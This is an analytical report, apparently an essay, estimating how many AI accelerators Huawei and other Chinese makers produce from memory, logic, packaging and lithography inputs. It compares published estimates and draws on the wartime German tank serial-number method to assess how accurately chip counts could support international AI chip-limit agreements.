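Packaging companies need machines to place and bond dies, so toolmakers' sales offer indirect evidence of new capacity. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. The increase fits a rapid expansion of Chinese packaging, but the share alone does not establish how much Besi sold there. Sales to China rose by 67 percent if Besi's total sales were flat, and more than doubled if its sales to the rest of the world were flat. The share would also have reached 45 percent if sales to China had stayed flat and sales elsewhere had fallen by 55 percent.

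Besi's revenue in euros would resolve that question, but it would not show what the machines are used for. Chip packagers use bonding machines on chips for phones, cars and many other products, and some of the factories in China belong to foreign companies. A few large orders can also distort a single quarter's revenue, and buyers may stockpile machines if they expect new export controls.

Packaging AI accelerators takes few of these machines. The 750,000 accelerators with HBM in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate require about 7.8 million attachments, including those in failed packages. Thirteen machines could make them all in a year, even if each ran for 6,000 hours at only 100 attachments an hour (an assumed, deliberately slow rate). A purchase that small could easily go unnoticed in Besi's accounts. Stacking the memory takes many more attachments, so a surge in orders might be better evidence of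 HBM production than of accelerator packaging.

### Why packaging is a weak constraint

According to Patel and colleagues, export controls cover some packaging tools, including the advanced bonders that South Korea's Hanmi makes for stacking HBM3. But Chinese companies can make do with older bonders, and they can still buy machines that bond whole wafers and Japanese tools for making the vertical holes in memory chips.

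Packaging also needs much less precise lithography than logic does. The finest wiring in SJ's organic interposers is 2 micrometers wide, coarse enough to print with much older machines than the immersion scanners used for 7 nm-class chips. SJ is also testing Chinese suppliers' equipment and materials, so a tighter foreign ban might slow expansion without stopping it.

New packaging capacity costs much less than new logic capacity. SJ's 8.4 billion yuan project, which includes equipment to put bumps on another 80,000 wafers a month, costs about $75 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly packaging capacity. SMIC's spending implies roughly $210 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly logic capacity. A packaging wafer holds interposers for 21 910Cs, while a logic wafer supplies good dies for about seven at the defect density in Epoch AI's illustration. Packaging capacity therefore costs about an eighth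 as much per accelerator. The difference is probably larger for 7 nm-class logic, because most of SMIC's expansion is for chips that are cheaper to make.

Expansion can also be quick. SJ's revenue from multi-chip packaging grew from 86 million yuan in 2022, when the company was still setting up production, to 2.08 billion in 2024. It broke ground on a 9.8 billion yuan plant in Jiangyin in May 2026 and a 10 billion yuan plant for vertical stacking in Shanghai in June. According to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026), Beijing is turning to advanced packaging in its pursuit of self-reliance, so companies that want to expand can probably count on official support.

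Growth has slowed sharply since. In the first half of 2026, SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip packaging revenue was only 2.6 percent higher than a year earlier. The company says core materials for this kind of packaging were in short supply in China, but does not name them. If the shortage was of HBM, then memory was limiting SJ's packaging output, as most analysts would expect. If it was of interposers or substrates, packaging itself may have been closer to its limit than the planned capacity suggests. The slow growth could also mean that SJ's existing lines were full, or that more customers were bringing their own interposers.

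Accelerators without HBM weaken the ceiling further. The Ascend 950PR's memory appears to sit too far from the compute dies to share an interposer with them. Huawei could connect the two compute dies with a small interposer or through the substrate. Chen and Li note that substrate connections are a conventional way to combine several dies under Chinese industry standards, though they perform worse than an interposer. If Huawei chose the substrate, half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would use no interposer capacity.

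Counting substrates might therefore work better than counting interposers, because every packaged accelerator needs a substrate, with or without HBM. Analysts would need data on deliveries of large substrates by size and customer, and would have to exclude those for server processors and network chips. To calculate a ceiling from the packaging lines themselves, they would need each company's interposer wafer capacity, the size of the interposers and the share of packages that pass the final test. The number of packages that pass would be better still, because it would measure output directly and analysts wouldn't have to assume a yield.

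## How far published estimates differ and how they have fared

The table below shows which of the four inputs limits Huawei by converting the 2026 supply of each into finished Ascend 910Cs at a 70 percent packaging yield, first with favorable assumptions and then with unfavorable ones. Both logic figures assume that three-eighths of SMIC's advanced wafers go to Ascends.

| Input | Favorable case | 910Cs | Unfavorable case | 910Cs |
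|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 180 ASML scanners, 3,600 wafers a month each, 43% die yield | 95 million | Same scanners, 900 wafers a month each, 20% die yield | 11 million |
| Logic wafers | 60,000 wafers a month, 43% die yield | 3.3 million | 20,000 wafers a month, 20% die yield | 500,000 |
| Packaging | SJ Semiconductor's planned 16,000 wafers a month | 2.8 million | SJ's 2025 revenue at 5,000 yuan a package | 730,000 |
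| HBM | 7 million stacks | 610,000 | 2 million stacks | 175,000 |

Memory limits production in both cases. In the favorable case, the next scarcest input is packaging, which could support 4.6 times as many 910Cs as memory could. In the unfavorable case, it is logic, which could support 2.9 times as many. Lithography could support at least 60 times as many as memory.

Logic becomes a tighter limit than memory only if the low logic estimate is combined with the high memory estimate. Logic would then support 500,000 chips and memory 610,000. This would require SMIC to have only a third of the capacity that SemiAnalysis estimates and a yield no better than in early 2025, China to obtain as much memory as the highest forecast, and Huawei to have no dies left over from 2025.

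The Ascend 950PR appears to use no HBM, so HBM supply does not limit Huawei's total output. Published estimates for 2026 therefore differ partly over how many 950PRs Huawei will make.

### Published figures for 2025 and 2026

The lowest well-known estimate is 200,000 chips, which the US Commerce Department gave Congress in June 2025 without explaining its method. A few months later, people familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg higher numbers, which appear in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. JP Morgan estimated how many dies Chinese factories would supply, according to 3DTested.

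Two American think tanks published estimates in December 2025, during the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations gave a median case and a deliberately high one. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) expressed China's output as a share of American output.

Market researchers count sales instead. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, a Reuters story published by Khaleej Times, reports shipments recorded by the research firm IDC, and DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of high-end accelerators for cloud data centers. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report on how many Ascend chips Huawei expected to ship in 2026.

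| Source | Published | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | – | Ascends Huawei could make | Undisclosed |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept. 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | All Ascends in 2025, 910Cs in 2026 | Supply model |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | About 300,000 | 600,000 | 910Cs | People familiar with the plans |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | – | Up to 1.6 million | Ascend dies | People familiar with the plans |
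| JP Morgan | 2025 | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 | Chinese-made dies for Huawei | Bank's estimate |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Dec. 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) | 910Cs in 2025, 910Cs and 950s in 2026 | Other published estimates |
| IFP | Dec. 2025 | 1–4% of US output | 1–2% of US output | AI chips from all Chinese makers | Die and memory estimates |
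| IDC | 2026 | 812,000 | – | Huawei AI chips shipped | Market research |
| DIGITIMES | Undated | – | Over 1.06 million | Huawei's share of high-end cloud accelerators | Market research |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Ascends produced | Supply model for 2026 |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | – | 1.5 million | Ascends Huawei expects to ship | Company expectation |

### Where the estimates really disagree

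The highest published estimate of finished chips is four times the lowest for 2025 and eight times the lowest for 2026. Much of that spread comes from counting different things.

The difference between dies and packages causes the most confusion when comparing estimates. Bloomberg's figure for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, while Epoch's is 1.5 million packages. Every chip in Epoch's mix has two dies, so its estimate requires 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's figure. The estimates therefore do differ, although Huawei may have raised its plans after Bloomberg's sources spoke.

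For 2025, the same conversion brings Bloomberg's figure closer to the other estimates. CryptoRank's *Huawei to double AI chip output in 2026, targeting 1.6 million dies* puts the 2025 total at about 1 million dies. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of them. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei's total would be up to 700,000 Ascends, 13 percent below Patel and colleagues' 805,000. The mix still differs, since Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs, more than twice as many as Bloomberg's sources did.

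JP Morgan's figure covers only dies made in China. 3DTested treats each die as roughly one accelerator, which would be right for the 910B but would double the count for the 910C, which uses two dies. If all 600,000 to 650,000 dies went into 910Cs and 70 percent of packages worked, Huawei would get 210,000 to 230,000 accelerators, close to the Commerce Department's 200,000. American officials may have been estimating what Chinese factories could supply without the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC, though the published accounts of the testimony mention no such restriction.

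Analysts can also attach the wrong year to an estimate they cite. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators in 2025 because of the memory shortage. But the SemiAnalysis report by Patel and colleagues had put 2025 at 805,000 and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The Council probably used the forecast for the wrong year, unless it was citing another SemiAnalysis estimate. It also described its own high case of 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher number three months earlier.

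Estimates of China's output as a share of American output vary with the number format and with which chips are counted. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Both ends of that range count the same chips, but the low end compares them in 8-bit arithmetic, while the high end uses 4-bit performance for Nvidia's newest chips.

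IFP's estimate of 1 to 2 percent for 2026 falls between two figures from Epoch AI, which puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power with memory from every source and about half a percent with Chinese-made HBM alone. All of these analysts agree that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but their estimates of how far differ several-fold. That difference matters more for counting chips than for the argument over exports.

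### How the 2025 estimates fared

IDC's figure of 812,000 is the closest available to an actual outcome for 2025. It is within 1 percent of the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues published with almost four months of the year left. It is also twice the Council's median and four times the official American figure.

The match with SemiAnalysis is probably less exact than it looks, because IDC seems to use a broader category. Chinese companies' 1.65 million cards were 41 percent of IDC's total, so the whole market was about 4 million. Subtracting the Chinese cards and AMD's 160,000 leaves about 2.2 million, mostly from Nvidia. But ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1.5 million H20s, Nvidia's main legal product there, over the chip's whole time on sale. It also estimates that China had bought only 32,500 of AMD's MI308X, a fifth of IDC's AMD total for one year. IDC must therefore be counting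 weaker cards too, and its Huawei figure may include small chips that a supply model would leave out.

Revenue provides a separate test. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Dividing by each estimate gives the average price Huawei would have needed:

| Units in 2025 | Average revenue per unit |
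|---|---|
| 200,000 | $37,500 |
| 400,000 | $18,750 |
| 805,000 | $9,300 |

At the start of 2026 a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan, or $13,400 at the exchange rate in China Economic Review. At that price, $7.5 billion in revenue would equal 560,000 boards. The true number was probably higher, because large customers pay less than the quoted price and the 910B is a weaker chip. If the revenue included networking equipment and other system parts, the number was lower. Revenue therefore doesn't show whether 500,000 or 800,000 is closer, but it makes 200,000 very hard to believe as a count of everything Huawei sold.

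### A forecast for 2026 and what followed

SemiAnalysis did well on 2025, but its forecast for 2026 looks much worse at first sight. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM, and that output would fall if nobody smuggled memory. Epoch later estimated 1.5 million, five to six times what Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory to support.

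Epoch's breakdown by memory source makes it possible to trace the gap. This table starts from the low end of the forecast:

| Step | Ascends |
|---|---|
| Forecast from Chinese HBM | 250,000 |
| 950PRs without HBM | + 750,000 |
| 910Cs from the stockpile left at the end of 2025 | + 280,000 |
| Chips that depend on smuggled memory | + 230,000 |
| Smaller contribution from Chinese HBM | − 10,000 |
| Epoch's estimate | 1,500,000 |

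The 950PR accounts for 60 percent of the gap of 1.25 million. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory, so they misjudged what Huawei would build and customers would buy. Smuggling, which they had explicitly excluded, accounts for 18 percent. The remaining stockpile accounts for 22 percent. They thought it would be gone by the end of 2025, and Epoch may have overestimated what was left.

SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would get enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 accelerators, and Epoch's estimate is 240,000. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because Epoch expects Huawei to get less Chinese HBM but to use less in each chip. SemiAnalysis assumed eight stacks per chip and no packaging losses, so its 250,000 chips need about 2 million stacks. Epoch assumed four stacks per chip and an 80 percent packaging yield, so its 240,000 chips need 1.2 million.

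The forecast was also closer when measured in computing power. Its 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs equal about 190,000 to 230,000 H100s, while Epoch's 1.5 million Ascends equal 880,000 H100s. That is roughly four times the forecast, compared with five or six times by chip count.

These comparisons are between estimates, because no full count of 2026 shipments will be available until 2027. The chips that use domestic HBM are the least certain part of Epoch's total. Downing reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Without those chips, the total falls to 1.26 million. If SemiAnalysis was also right that the foreign stockpile had run out, and smuggled memory supplied only the 80,000 950DTs, the total would be 830,000. SemiAnalysis would then have been right that Huawei could not reach a million, although its reasoning would have been wrong.

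Expected revenue gives some support to the larger number. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders received by the end of April, mostly for the 950PR. At prices from the start of the year, Epoch's 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.7 billion and its 430,000 910Cs $5.8 billion, a total of $12.5 billion, which is close to Huawei's forecast. But the same prices would overstate 2025 revenue, since SemiAnalysis's 653,000 910Cs alone would have brought in $8.8 billion. If actual prices in 2026 are lower by a similar proportion, $12 billion would pay for at least 1.3 million of these chips.

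The revenue forecast provides little information about the 950DT, which was due only in the fourth quarter. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 each, the 950DT's 320,000 units would add $6.4 billion. If Huawei reports revenue well above $12 billion for the year, the cause could as easily be higher prices as higher output, since the price of a 950PR rose by a third in about eight months.

Huawei's claims about market share are of almost no use for estimating how many AI chips China makes. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that his company's share there had fallen to zero, as Tom's Hardware reports, so Huawei could have passed Nvidia with very few chips.

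### The other Chinese makers

An estimate of Huawei's production leaves out about half of the accelerators that Chinese companies sell. In IDC's count for 2025, Alibaba's T-Head shipped about 265,000 cards, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each. Hygon had 5 percent of Chinese companies' shipments (roughly 82,000 cards), MetaX 4 percent (roughly 66,000) and Iluvatar CoreX 3 percent (roughly 50,000).

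AI chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei are much weaker on average than Huawei's. ChinaTalk's cumulative totals for nine of these makers add up to about 1.2 million chips but only 204,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.17 per chip. Huawei's 1.25 million 910Bs and 910Cs come to about 701,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.56 per chip. So the nine makers supplied nearly half of the combined units but less than a quarter of the computing power.

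Their output is also easier to check, because several of them have sold shares to the public or plan to. ChinaTalk relies partly on company reports for its smaller totals, such as 53,000 chips for Iluvatar and 25,000 for Moore Threads up to the middle of 2025. The evidence is vaguer for companies that publish less. China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* cites sources close to Alibaba, who said only that T-Head had shipped "several hundred thousand" chips. That description is consistent with ChinaTalk's total of 470,000, but it would also fit a total of 250,000.

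The market researchers disagree about the total. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million for AI cards in general. If DIGITIMES counted all of Huawei's 812,000, other Chinese companies would have shipped only about 90,000 between them. More likely, DIGITIMES leaves out many of the weaker chips, including some of Huawei's.

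Similarly, JP Morgan estimated that Cambricon would get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, a quarter of the number of Cambricon cards that IDC counted. Smaller chips or older stock may explain the difference, but JP Morgan's wafer figures alone were not enough to derive Cambricon's shipments.

### Counting all of China's computing power

Counts of all the AI computing power available to China offer another, less precise check on the production estimates. ChinaTalk made two, and its supply-side count came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. For the demand-side count, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need for training models and for each kind of use. His largest category of everyday use is businesses that pay for access to AI models, which he put at about 40 percent of the American level. He warned that companies disclose little about this, that surveillance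 and recommendation systems are hard to assess, and that he had probably missed some uses.

The demand-side count also came to roughly 2.8 million, and ChinaTalk says its writers compared notes only after finishing. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the two counts as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". Agreement this close took a good deal of luck. The supply-side count has a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If the demand-side count is equally uncertain and neither count is biased, two independent results would fall within 12 percent of each other only about one time in five.

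The total is very weak evidence of how many chips Huawei made, because Huawei accounts for only a quarter of the supply-side count. If Huawei had made twice as many, the total would rise to 3.5 million, still well inside the range.

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited an official Chinese speech, posted on the National Data Administration's website, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a million billion operations per second). The comment does not specify the number format. The total is equivalent to 1.61 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 803,000 if it refers to 8-bit.

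ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, excluding those rented abroad, is 1.82 million. The 16-bit reading of the official total is only 11 percent lower. But officials may not have counted smuggled chips, and without those ChinaTalk's figure falls to 1.36 million, which would make the 16-bit reading 18 percent higher. The 8-bit reading would be far too low in either case. This comparison is a useful check on the order of magnitude, but it would be more useful if the government said what it had counted.

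Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. This implies a total near 2 million, compared with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Excluding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad from ChinaTalk's count removes most of the difference. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is still 46 percent higher than ChinaTalk's.

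### How many of these estimates are independent

Many of these estimates rely on the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent. Epoch takes its figures for the memory stockpile and CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk takes its Huawei totals from Epoch. IFP cites SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. The Council built its median case on others' published numbers. If SemiAnalysis miscounted the Samsung memory, several of these estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

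The other common source is Huawei's own plans and expectations. Half of Epoch's total of 1.5 million chips is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned to ship. Only the other half, the chips with HBM, comes from Epoch's own model of the memory supply. Epoch notes that its total closely matches the Wall Street Journal's figure, but that figure is also what Huawei expected to ship. Bloomberg's production targets and the Financial Times' revenue forecast likewise describe what Huawei planned or expected.

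A standard formula shows how much shared sources reduce the value of extra estimates. If *n* estimates are equally uncertain and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, they are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors in four estimates have a correlation of 0.8, together they are about as informative as 1.2 independent estimates. The 0.8 is a guess, but a reasonable one for analysts who share their main inputs. Adding six more such estimates would barely change the result. One figure from a separate source would add more information than those six, even if it were less precise.

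IDC's shipment figures are the best candidate for an independent check on 2025, although IDC may have relied partly on what Huawei told it. The teardowns are certainly independent of both Huawei and SemiAnalysis, but they confirm only that Huawei used foreign parts and don't show how many chips it made. Company prospectuses are also independent, but they cover Huawei's smaller rivals and suppliers, not Huawei.

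### The wartime estimates of German tanks

Estimates of a rival's secret production can rarely be checked against reliable records. The best-known exception comes from the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, 1947) describes how Allied economists estimated German tank output from the serial numbers on captured tanks, and compares the results with German records seized after the war.

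The reasoning is simple. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upward, and the Allies capture a random sample. The highest number they see is probably a little below the total, by about the average gap between the numbers in the sample. If *k* is the number of tanks captured and *m* the highest serial number, the estimate is:

Total ≈ *m* + *m* ÷ *k* − 1

With ten captured tanks and a highest number of 180, the estimate is 197. In practice the economists relied heavily on gearbox numbers, which ran in unbroken sequences. Their results for monthly production were far better than those of conventional intelligence:

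| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimates were off by 39, 10 and 4 percent. Conventional intelligence estimates were too high by a factor of 4.5 to 8. The American figure for Huawei in 2025 was too low by a similar factor, if it covered all Ascend chips and IDC's count is roughly right.

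Serial numbers worked for estimating German tank production because they came from finished tanks, so the economists did not have to know how much steel Germany had or how much of it went to other uses. Applying the method to Huawei's Ascend chips would require a fairly random sample of chips and serial numbers assigned in order. Analysts can obtain only a few chips, and Huawei could easily scramble its numbering if it knew about the method.

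The economists also made one estimate that resembles an input count. They used the wheels of two captured Panther tanks to work out how many molds the Germans were using, and British wheel makers told them how many wheels a mold could produce in a month. They estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944, and German records showed 276. A count of HBM stacks converts less directly into a number of Ascend chips, because an Ascend may need eight stacks, four or none, while every Panther needed the same number of wheels.

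## How much error an agreement on chip numbers could bear

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Limits on chips are still proposals, but several research groups have drafted agreements that would impose them. Each government would declare how many AI chips it has, and the other would have to decide whether to believe the number.

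### What a ceiling can prove about a declaration

An input ceiling limits how many chips a country could have left out:

Undeclared chips ≤ ceiling − declared chips

If China declared 1 million accelerators and its inputs could support 1.5 million, it could be hiding at most 500,000, or half as many as it declared. It could also be hiding none, because it may not have used all of those inputs to build chips.

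A government can therefore use a ceiling to prove that a declaration is too high, but not that it is too low. Catching an inflated declaration would be useful if an agreement froze each country's stock at its declared level, because a country that overstated its stock could keep building until it reached that level. To prove that a declaration is too low, a government needs a floor, such as a count of installed accelerators that exceeds the declared total.

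China could easily have room to hide more than half as many chips as it declares. Chinese HBM would be enough for about 1.1 million Ascend 950DTs in 2027 under the central assumptions and 2.5 million under favorable ones. If China made 1.1 million and declared every one, it could not use input counts alone to disprove an accusation that it was hiding another 1.4 million. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

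Production ceilings also leave out imported chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. That range spans 900,000 chips, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output (880,000 H100-equivalents). Counting Huawei's production perfectly would not reduce this uncertainty.

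The same subtraction works better for the world as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This method requires a known total, which Nvidia's sales make possible for most of the world's chips but which is missing for Huawei.

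### Whether intelligence agencies could count to within 5 percent

One of the simplest proposals is for each country to destroy an agreed share of its chips once AI reaches a certain level of capability. It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a chip has been destroyed than to check what a working chip is computing. But each side needs a good estimate of how many chips the other started with.

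Supporters of an agreement on chip numbers think intelligence agencies could probably estimate the total number of chips to within 5 percent, which they consider enough for a minimal version of the deal. They don't expect either country to hide chips until quite late, so ordinary business records should exist for most of them. Each government could also help by showing what it has during the negotiations.

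Skeptics point out that two prominent estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by 50 percent, and doubt that American or Chinese intelligence agencies will produce better estimates than independent researchers in the next few years. Sharing production records might not resolve the uncertainty, because each government could reasonably distrust what the other country's chipmakers wrote about their own output, especially if leaders had to decide quickly.

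The disagreement among published estimates somewhat overstates the problem, because they count different things and an agreement would define what counts. Still, keeping the error within 5 percent would be hard. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. Those chips are among the best documented in the world, yet the mistake inflated its estimate of total computing power by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent, which is the whole margin. Of the three wartime estimates of monthly German tank production that used serial numbers, only one came within 5 percent of the actual figure.

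Intelligence agencies may have sources inside Chinese companies that no public researcher can match, but outsiders cannot judge how good those sources are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence among six ways to verify compliance and describes its effectiveness as unclear. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation, which suggests it considers their current methods inadequate.

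### Deep cuts need better counts than freezes

The skeptics also argue that a deeper cut requires a more accurate count. Suppose a country declares 100 chips, has 5 more that nobody counted and agrees to destroy 90 percent. It should have 10 chips left, but it has 15, or 50 percent more than intended. (If the uncounted chips are 5 percent of the true total, the excess is 45 percent.) In general:

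Excess over the limit = undeclared chips ÷ chips the agreement allows

| Agreement | Chips allowed, if 100 declared | Excess with 5 undeclared | Excess with 50 undeclared | Undeclared chips that cause a 10% excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Cut by half | 50 | 10% | 100% | 5 |
| Cut by 90% | 10 | 50% | 500% | 1 |

An estimate accurate to within 5 percent would probably be enough for a freeze, and perhaps for a 50 percent cut. A 90 percent cut requires an estimate accurate to within 1 percent for a comparable result. If the only evidence is a ceiling 50 percent above the declaration, a country could keep six times as many chips as a 90 percent cut allows, as the column for 50 undeclared chips shows.

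A cap on growth depends on how consistent the estimates are from year to year. Suppose a country with 100 chips may add 20 in a year. If the other side always undercounts by 5 percent, it will see the stock go from 95 to 114, which is still growth of 20 percent because the constant error cancels out. But if each year's estimate could independently be 5 percent too high or too low, the estimated increase could be anywhere from about 12 to 28 chips, and a serious violation might look like compliance. Estimating production directly is safer, since even a 20 percent error in 20 new chips is only 4 chips.

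A complete halt to production is easier to check than a cap, because inspectors only need to establish that a factory is idle, not measure its output. But the halt would have to cover packaging as well as wafer production, because Huawei could otherwise keep finishing accelerators from its stockpile of unpackaged dies.

Some agreements would need more accuracy than any production estimate could provide. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. By their figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in 1.2 days. At that rate, one percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, or 8,800 H100-equivalents, would need about 32 hours. Inspectors would have to locate the actual chips because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number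 of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

### How yearly errors add up

Most of these agreements concern the stock of chips, which analysts estimate by adding up several years of production. Suppose a country makes 1 million accelerators a year and each annual estimate is off by 100,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and after five years the total is off by about 224,000 (100,000 × √5), or 4.5 percent. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is off by 500,000, or 10 percent.

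Errors in estimates of Chinese production are likely to be in the same direction from year to year. An analyst who underestimates CXMT's yield this year will probably underestimate it next year, because the evidence comes from the same sources. If production is growing quickly, errors from different years also average out less. When output doubles every year, the latest year accounts for slightly more than half of a five-year total, so the stock estimate is hardly better than the estimate of the latest year's production.

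Because unused parts carry over to the next year, a government should compare total supplies with total declarations over the whole period. It must also subtract chips that have worn out, and a country could falsely claim that working chips had failed. To prevent this, the draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

### What the proposals would monitor

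Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor following chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering critical components, recording how many chips each factory makes and sells, and tracking who holds each chip afterwards. An international body modeled on the nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorates would coordinate the reporting and inspections.

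The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further. It would monitor factories that make HBM and logic dies, then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. The governing council could limit annual output and would have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment unanimously. Each country would have to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

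Factory inspections are less common in these proposals than chip registries. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three would inspect chip factories and two would cap output.

These plans generally assume that a handful of companies control the supply chain. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies make HBM and that ASML alone makes EUV machines. China's supply chain already includes a different set of companies:

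| Stage | Dominant suppliers worldwide | Chinese producers or substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC, reportedly Hua Hong, possibly plants linked to Huawei |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, with XMC and others at an earlier stage |
| Packaging | TSMC | SJ Semiconductor, JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Lithography | ASML | ASML immersion scanners already in China, first machines from Aishengna |

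The assumption holds reasonably well for the world's computing power, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026, but it fails for a count of Chinese chips. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring EUV machines as a good place to start, but this would reveal nothing about Huawei's current output because SMIC has no EUV machines. They also suggest recognizing AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM, so inspectors who relied on that feature could miss half of Huawei's units in 2026.

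China's own supply chain is concentrated too. SMIC makes most of the country's advanced logic, and CXMT is likely to make most of its HBM, so inspectors would have few sites to visit, but getting access to them would be difficult. Harack and colleagues distinguish between unilateral verification, which a country can carry out alone, and cooperative verification, which requires the other country's participation. As Chinese equipment and parts replace foreign ones, counting Chinese chips depends more on Beijing's cooperation.

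Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still consider monitoring quite feasible. That seems right if China has joined the agreement and admitted inspectors, but it is much less convincing for the years before an agreement, when each side has to decide what baseline to accept. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could give the two countries more scope to cooperate on cross-border risks.

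The baseline is also a problem for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Its recommended plan would track 98.5 percent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the same percentage applied to China, about 42,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use would go untracked. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each country would still have to trust the other's initial declaration. Nobody can confirm that inspectors have tracked 98.5 percent of the chips without knowing how many there are. Input ceilings are one of the few independent checks on that total, but they are far too loose to confirm it that precisely.

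### How a limit would change the incentives

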